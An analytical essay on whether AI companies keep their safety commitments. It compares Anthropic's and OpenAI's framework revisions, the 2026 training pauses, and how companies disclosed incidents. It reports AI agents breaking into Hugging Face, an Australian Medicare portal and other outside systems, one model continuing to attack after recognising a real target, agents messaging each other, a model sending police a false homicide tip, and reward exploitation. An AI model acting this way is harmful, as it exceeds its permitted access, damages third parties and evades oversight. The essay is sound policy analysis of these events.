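The assumption is reasonable, because a company that looks for dangers is more likely to find them. But simply comparing scores with accidents could easily mislead. The companies with the highest safety grades also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage. OpenAI came second in the safety index in July 2026, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack might have been worse without its precautions. IBM scored high on transparency, but its small models may be fairly safe regardless of how much it discloses.

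To find out whether higher scores go with lower risk, researchers would have to compare companies whose models have similar capabilities. They would also need a count of accidents that didn't rely on the companies' own reports, because otherwise a company that reported every accident would look more dangerous than one that hid them.

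## Whether commitments hold when they become expensive

A company can publish a good safety framework and abandon it once following it starts to cost money. It helps to compare cases on the same four points: what the company promised, what keeping the promise would have cost, what the company did, and whether anyone outside the company could check.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied dangerous capabilities to levels of protection. One level, ASL-3, consists of safeguards against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and against theft by anyone other than governments. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that if a model in training became too capable for the security in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented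 the ASL-3 Security Standard". It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had first reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

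| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short of the risk | Use equally strong stopgaps, or else withdraw the model or pause training | No general duty to stop, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |
| A rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but its board and trust must approve if the comparison with rivals weighs heavily |
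| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | The general duty to pause applies | Delay until there is a strong case for safety or the lead has gone |
| All close rivals can show strong safety measures | The general duty to pause applies | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

The remaining duties to delay apply only in unusual conditions. They concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. For either duty to apply, Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, is containing the risk. If it can't tell how close its competitors are or whether they are containing the risk, neither duty applies.

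Keeping the old pledge had been affordable until then. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Higher levels might have been harder to meet. The company cited the research organisation RAND, which considers it currently impossible to secure model weights against the most capable states. The pledge could therefore have led to an indefinite pause while competitors carried on.

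Anthropic said it made the change mainly because, if careful companies stop and others don't, the least careful set the pace, which is almost exactly the race argument. It also blamed the political climate and the poor state of testing. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive.

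In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem. Under the old policy, a company that declared its model dangerous would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. A stricter promise can therefore produce less honest reports if the company judges its own models. This is a good argument for changing the old policy, but Anthropic could also have addressed the problem by having someone else judge its models.

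Critics mostly objected to the loss of trust. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its retreat as an excuse. They later came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and partly because they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

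The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could also loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing was awkward, but Anthropic may be right in arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger.

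Anyone can follow these changes, because Anthropic publishes each version of its framework with a list of what is new. Stelling and colleagues complained that without such lists, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether a model had reached a threshold.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was sincere and gave way under pressure, or made the promise for credit. It explained its retreat at length and kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead, as one would expect of a sincere company. But it withdrew the pledge before it had to stop anything, and admitted that rivals were not yet racing ahead while it paused, which was the situation it feared. Williams and Freund pointed out that a company with this view of the problem ought to campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since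 partly addressed their criticism through its election spending and Amodei's call for mandatory audits.

Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to version 3.4, from July 2026, the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no duty to delay applies. Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint most of the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But fewer staff may now see those reports in full, because Anthropic used to promise full copies to all regular staff and now promises them to at least 200 people. It has also twice revised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it says has been hard to define. Most of the duty to delay depends on that threshold, so these revisions matter as much as the wording about pauses.

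### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Its previous rule barred the release of any model it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective. OpenAI's website still carried this exception in June 2026, two months before the company announced another rewrite of the framework.

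OpenAI's exception is a condition of its promise, so using it would not break the promise, and outsiders could notice because OpenAI must announce when it does so. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's system is high-risk and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception, so one careless competitor could have let both companies abandon their stricter standards. Stelling and colleagues warned that if companies measure their risk against their competitors', they could all weaken their standards together.

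OpenAI has had to interrupt its own work to apply another part of the framework. It had promised to halt development if a model reached Critical, its highest danger threshold. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified what it would require of such a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

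OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited release of the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

This is probably the best example of a written promise that took effect when it was inconvenient. OpenAI held back work on its most valuable unreleased model for several weeks and restricted who could use its most dangerous abilities. But the promise left open the hardest question, which was what a Critical model needed. OpenAI had to decide that while it had one waiting to launch, and it judged for itself whether Astra met the standard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject its safety group's recommendations, subject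 to oversight by a board committee. Outsiders can see that the promise caused a delay, but they can't tell whether it was long enough.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. The promises that go furthest are probably also the easiest to withdraw, because the law does not require them.

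### Models released before their safety reports

Companies have failed to publish system cards on time, even though doing so delays them by a few weeks at most and anyone can see whether they have done it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI also released Grok 4 without one.

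A model card published after launch is better than none, but customers can't use it to decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and outside experts can't use it to raise objections beforehand. A company also decides when a promise applies if it can avoid the promise by calling a model experimental or less than frontier.

These lapses are small, but they are evidence against the hope that exposure keeps companies honest. In the earlier example, a high enough chance of detection deterred a company from signing an empty pledge. Here detection was certain, but the companies broke their promises anyway. Either they expected to lose very little, or they were in such a hurry that they accepted the loss. In both cases, companies seem to need a stronger penalty than bad press to keep their promises.

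### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies also made sacrifices in 2026, mostly without any written promise that clearly required them.

| What the company held back | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of the Mythos models | February to June | Released with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August | Limited release from 3 September |
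| OpenAI: training to prepare models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Largest planned run, also on hold, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Unclear for the tests |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September | Work resumed with tighter controls |
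| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: initial training of a new model | More than a month | Anthropic improved its protection against theft |

Most of these cases began with an accident. OpenAI's pauses in August came a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended its tests after its models broke into outside systems. OpenAI maintained that its new measures were not just a response to the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That is partly true, because the company also had to worry about Astra's capabilities, but it probably would not have made so many changes that month without the attack.

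The companies stopped only part of their work. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied only to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and only to training that prepared models for release. In September it stopped work on its most capable models. It could keep selling its existing models throughout. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that work would be on hold for "as long as it takes to get there", until training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the pause.

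The pause may still have been more than show, because OpenAI did change how it works. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. These are OpenAI's own claims, but unlike most promises to be careful, they are specific enough for an outside evaluator to test.

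Anthropic's delayed training run differs from the other cases because the risk was theft rather than a public accident. The Indian Express (2026) reported the delay from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. A prospectus is a better source than a blog post, since a company can be liable to investors for serious misstatements in it. But it is not neutral, because investors who worry about AI accidents may like to hear that the company is careful.

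Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns. Its length and cost are unclear, so it is weak evidence for either view.

### What caution cost

There are no reliable estimates of what these decisions cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the most concrete figure, reporting that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring is an ongoing expense, so it may end up costing more than the pauses that got more attention.

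Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a month's delay in training could cost. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 25% a month. If all this growth depended on new models, and the delay set it back by a month, revenue would be about 20% lower than otherwise, a loss of around $540 million a month at the average level for early 2026. The true cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic also grows by selling more of its existing models. Still, a company could plausibly lose hundreds of millions of dollars from such a delay.

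A pause also saves Anthropic little of its contracted spending on computing power, because it owes most of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. It has agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It could use some of the idle machines to serve customers, but if a longer pause left much of the capacity unused, Anthropic would be paying for it with less revenue coming in. Long pauses become harder to afford as contracts like these grow.

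Anthropic's rules for customers are a less dramatic test of its commitments. The company estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On first-half revenue alone, that would be roughly $0.8 to $1.1 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, though it expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. Some delay is fair, since an accusation may be wrong, and breaking commercial terms isn't necessarily dangerous. But the company has a financial reason to investigate slowly, and outsiders can't see whether it does.

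### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, companies do sacrifice commercial advantage for caution. OpenAI gave up a planned release just as Anthropic launched a new model, and Anthropic gave up more than a month of training while demand for its products was growing rapidly. Neither had clearly promised to do so. Companies that always put speed first would have patched the immediate problem and carried on.

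A sceptic would say that the pauses were short, mostly followed embarrassing incidents, and ended when the company chose. A company interested only in profit would also stop to repair a system that had just attacked another business, because a second attack could bring lawsuits and new laws. The pauses after incidents are therefore weak evidence of sincerity. The delays of Mythos and of Anthropic's training run are stronger evidence, because they came before any comparable public accident with those models. But Amodei said that Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held back Mythos, and in the race models, a company with a large lead is more careful.

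Some of the restraint was also less one-sided than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic probably both had training on hold for part of August, although they had not agreed to this. A company loses less by stopping when its main rival has stopped too.

The length of the pauses limits what one can conclude from them. Suppose a company loses k dollars for each day it pauses and needs d days to fix a danger. As before, H is the harm that the fix would prevent and s is the company's share of it. A profit-seeking company will wait for the fix if

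kd < sH.

Suppose a company loses $20 million for each day it pauses to fix a risk, and would bear $500 million of the harm if it didn't fix it. If it cares only about itself, it will wait up to 25 days. If the total harm is $5 billion, the public would want it to wait up to 250 days. A two-week fix is within both limits, so pausing for one doesn't show whether the company cares about the public. If the fix takes between 25 and 250 days, the public would want the company to wait, but a company that cares only about itself would not.

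Most of the pauses in 2026 lasted between 11 days and about two months. Mythos is the longest, at about four months, and Anthropic could still sell its other models. These pauses are therefore weak evidence on the decisive test, which is whether a company would wait so long for a fix that a rival overtook it. Anthropic's old pledge would in principle have required this, subject to its exception for dangerous rivals, but the company dropped the pledge partly because it thought keeping it would require too great a sacrifice. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The evidence suggests that companies will accept delays of weeks or a few months for a problem they know how to fix, but it gives much less reason to expect one of them to stop alone for a year.

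The public record probably makes companies look more cautious than they are. A company that pauses can take credit for it, as Anthropic did when Amodei listed decisions that had hurt it commercially, but one that discusses a pause and decides against it has little reason to tell anyone. Outsiders would need access to the decisions themselves, including the warnings that managers overruled, to learn how often that happens.

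## What happens when companies report their own incidents

OpenAI has disclosed some of the warnings that its staff missed or dismissed before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May 2026, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The attack came two weeks later. OpenAI admitted in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

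Accidents like this test a company's candour, because the company can often find out before anyone else and then has to decide whom to tell. Several AI companies faced that decision in 2026, after their models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or tests. Four of the cases have fairly complete timelines:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned, and from whom |
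|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except for one it was still trying to reach | 30 July, from Anthropic |
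| Google's model and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Date unclear | 18 September, from the Wall Street Journal and then Google |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's breaches come largely from the companies that caused them. The dates for the Medicare breach are better documented because the Australian government released its correspondence with OpenAI.

### Who spoke before they had to

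Anthropic has the best claim to candour. It described its breaches in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week after it started looking for them. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. It also disclosed details that reflect badly on its models. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

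But Anthropic had an easier decision than OpenAI, because OpenAI had already received the worst publicity and Anthropic could present its own case as milder. It listed several differences between the two cases and argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misconfigured test had left its models connected to the internet while their instructions said they weren't. That is a reasonable defence of the models, but a weaker one of the company, which had missed the earliest breaches for about three months.

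OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was less voluntary than it looked. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. By the time OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing quickly, but it could hardly have stayed silent for long.

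OpenAI's first public account was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI hadn't noticed until well after the threat had been contained. Both statements fit the dates OpenAI later gave. OpenAI's own alarm led to the discovery, but it came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI also left the warnings of May and June out of its first account.

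Those warnings became public five weeks later, in the technical report. In the meantime, AI executives pressed OpenAI for details and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). Whoever wrote the first account may not have known about the warnings. According to the technical report, staff saw in May that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't understood this in early July.

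OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to study the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warning signs of May and June, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about them, even though they bear most on whether its managers were careless.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled its breach of the Medicare portal much worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency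 that runs Medicare.

OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. When it published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, two weeks after its staff had written up the Medicare breach, the victim of that breach still did not know about it.

The notice was also poor. OpenAI sent it to an email address meant for tips from the public, and no one at the agency dealt with it for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI wrote that the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in its public statement of 28 September, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, but anyone who relied on the email would have had less reason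 to change the credentials. Both times, OpenAI reported no sign that the model had accessed patients' records.

The Australian government was slow too. Its systems failed to detect the breach, and the news took nine days to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the company isn't solely to blame for the last two weeks of public silence. Still, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay in notifying the government, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

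OpenAI apologised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it admitted that it "should have handled our response better" and disclosed activity on three other Australian government-related sites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), but Sam Altman did not attend.

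OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day OpenAI made the connection, but told another victim only after four weeks. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. A company's speed in one well-known case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will tell victims who have noticed nothing.

### Google's silence

Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that also tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

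Google's silence can be defended. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, that they suffered no harm, and that its model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. If Irregular had already warned the other developers, an announcement might have done little to improve safety.

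But Google made all these judgments itself. Customers and regulators couldn't ask how the breaches happened, or whether the model really did stop, because they didn't know about the breaches. By August they also had good reason to wonder which other companies had had similar accidents. Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to search their records, and a company that had searched and found an accident could have disclosed it with little extra downside.

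### How one report leads to another

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that it began its review "in response to this incident", two days after OpenAI's announcement, and looked for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the misconfiguration until then.

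Other companies can learn from a report like OpenAI's what kind of failure to look for, which matters when failures are rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. If it had read 1,000 runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so routine spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Its targeted search found all three incidents within two days.

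Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified the other companies around the same time, so the news that reached Google may well have started with OpenAI's announcement. Meta disclosed its own incident that summer. Because of Hugging Face, OpenAI also reviewed its older records and found the Australian breaches.

Several companies made changes as a result. OpenAI stopped using the internal model that had done most of the damage and locked away its weights. To make other users safer, it also told the maker of a widely used piece of software about flaws its agents had found. Anthropic said it would monitor its tests continuously, check its contractors more rigorously and seek an outside review from METR. Both companies also paused some training or testing. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side. These are the companies' own accounts, and they include plans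 as well as finished work.

Incidents continued after the changes, including another at OpenAI on 20 September. In October, Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. More reports don't necessarily mean that models are getting worse, since companies that search harder find more. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, relays a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm, and many were failed attempts.

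With that many episodes, a company can't announce each one, so it has to decide which are serious enough to announce. This gives it a lot of discretion even if it intends to be honest. OpenAI's staff may have seen the Medicare breach as one of many minor cases because it involved no patient records, though the Australian government clearly considered it more serious.

The company that reports an accident also gets little of the benefit. OpenAI bore the embarrassment of its announcement, which helped Anthropic find and close a gap and so protected organisations that were neither company's customers. This is another externality, this time a benefit. Companies don't count it, so left to themselves they will probably report less than would be useful to everyone else.

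### What candour costs

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report the same week. In it, the company acknowledged that it could have responded earlier and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. These disclosures are useful to other developers, but plaintiffs' lawyers could also use them against OpenAI.

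The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, and an official said the investigation had started before the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with some marketing material. Engadget reported, citing a source, that the agency also plans to take testimony from both companies' top executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that week, claiming it had broken consumer protection laws.

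The investigation also includes METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Brinsa writes that the FTC plans to request information from it. METR depends on companies for access to their records, and a company may show an evaluator less if it expects a regulator to obtain the evaluator's files.

The FTC opened its investigation before the disclosures, so it can't have done so to punish them. But it sent its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published the most about their accidents. The news reports did not name Google among the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most serious incidents, which is a good enough reason to start with them. Even so, an executive at another company might conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

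Under the law Brinsa describes, the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about something important, or that causes them substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. Honest reporting isn't itself an offence, and an incident report is legally risky mainly when it contradicts what the company told its customers. If a company advertises that its agents run in sealed environments, a report that they escaped is evidence that the claim was false. The company can avoid this problem by making its products match its claims, but also by making vaguer claims or writing vaguer reports.

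A simple calculation shows when scrutiny helps. Suppose a company finds a breach that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost R in lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, someone else exposes the breach with probability q, and the company then loses a larger amount, E, because it also looks dishonest. Silence is cheaper if

qE < R, or q < R/E.

If reporting an accident costs a company $20 million and being exposed after staying silent costs $80 million, silence saves money on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If investigators treat every reported accident as evidence, and this adds $20 million to both costs, the threshold rises to 40%. A company facing a 30% chance of exposure would then stay silent when it would previously have reported. But investigators can also demand internal records, and if that raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the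 company does better by reporting.

An investigation can therefore encourage or discourage honesty, depending on whether it does more to uncover hidden accidents or to punish reported ones. A regulator could encourage honesty by going easier on companies that report promptly. If that cut R to $10 million in the original example, a company would expect to save money by staying silent only if the chance of exposure was below 12.5%.

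Companies can avoid learning about their accidents, just as they can avoid testing their models. Anthropic found its breaches only because it chose to read its old records. A company that expects a search to lead to a subpoena may decide not to search, and then it can't warn the victims. Leniency for reporting accidents would therefore need to come with a duty to look for them.

Without outside scrutiny, companies decide what the public hears. The Medicare case is the best argument against letting them. OpenAI apologized after the prime minister's announcement, and the email with the mistaken statement about credentials became public only because ABC News obtained it. European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

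Delay can also hurt a company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, and thanked the company for its collaboration. Australia set up a taskforce, and its government can now cite the breach as another reason for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. The two cases differ in many ways, and Hugging Face had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But OpenAI would probably have had an easier time in Sydney if it had contacted the Australian government in August.

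### When employees do the disclosing

The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May knew something the company's incident leaders had missed. Employees are often the only people who could correct an incomplete account, but they may lose their jobs or break a contract by speaking up.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported the practice. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

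The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. They would allow current and former staff to discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

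Companies can fairly object to the last of these, because an employee may misjudge a risk or publish details that help an attacker. The signatories partly accepted this objection, agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. Such a channel might have been enough for the warnings in May, when the problem was that the right managers hadn't understood them. It would help less if managers understood a warning and decided to keep it quiet.

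Some whistleblowers have since gained legal protection. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also cover people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

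California's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Protected employees can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't mention journalists or foreign governments. It probably would not have protected an OpenAI engineer who had alerted Services Australia in August.

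Outsiders also have trouble telling when a company has retaliated. Several OpenAI researchers said in October 2026 that the company had fired them. The public rarely sees the personnel records that would explain such a dismissal, and the company may have legitimate reasons that it can't discuss. Other employees may become more cautious whatever the reason.

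## Cooperation between competing companies

AI companies can warn each other publicly, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, or privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that four of them founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. A company gives up little by sharing a private warning. It gives up more by letting a rival test its models, and potentially far more by slowing down along with its rivals.

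### Shared research and private warnings

The Frontier Model Forum has three tasks: to identify good practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments and academics share information. Members give up little by doing the first two. For example, the forum has published a technical report on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Agreeing on how to run such tests saves companies some work and doesn't require them to reveal what their next models can do.

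Warnings are more sensitive. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement on sharing three kinds of information, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as who might attack and how;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without human control.

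Capabilities are probably the hardest of the three kinds of information to share candidly, because a company that reports a dangerous capability also reveals its progress to competitors. The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes it as enabling members to share information, so a member that withholds information presumably doesn't violate it.

Outsiders see little of this exchange. Chris Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the forum publishes some information on its website and keeps a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. The channel's privacy keeps effective jailbreaks away from attackers, but it leaves the public dependent on the forum's own account of how well the channel works. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks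 and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that its members share less than it would like.

The accidents of 2026 tested the channel, which had existed for more than a year when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May. If OpenAI had told the other members, Anthropic might have searched its records two months earlier, instead of after OpenAI's public announcement. But the failure may have been inside OpenAI, since its incident leaders hadn't understood the warnings.

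### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their own models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with harmful requests, or tried to protect themselves from being shut down. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, including Anthropic's.

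OpenAI tested whether Claude followed the right instructions when they conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, and schemed against its users. Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, it refused up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

Each company therefore published results that favoured its rival in some respects, which is good evidence that competitors can examine each other without turning the exercise into advertising. Both companies also risked fairly little. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to show the other an unreleased system, and no finding could delay a launch. The results weren't a fair comparison of the two companies' models, because the scenarios were artificial and each company had developed its tests while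 working on its own models.

Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

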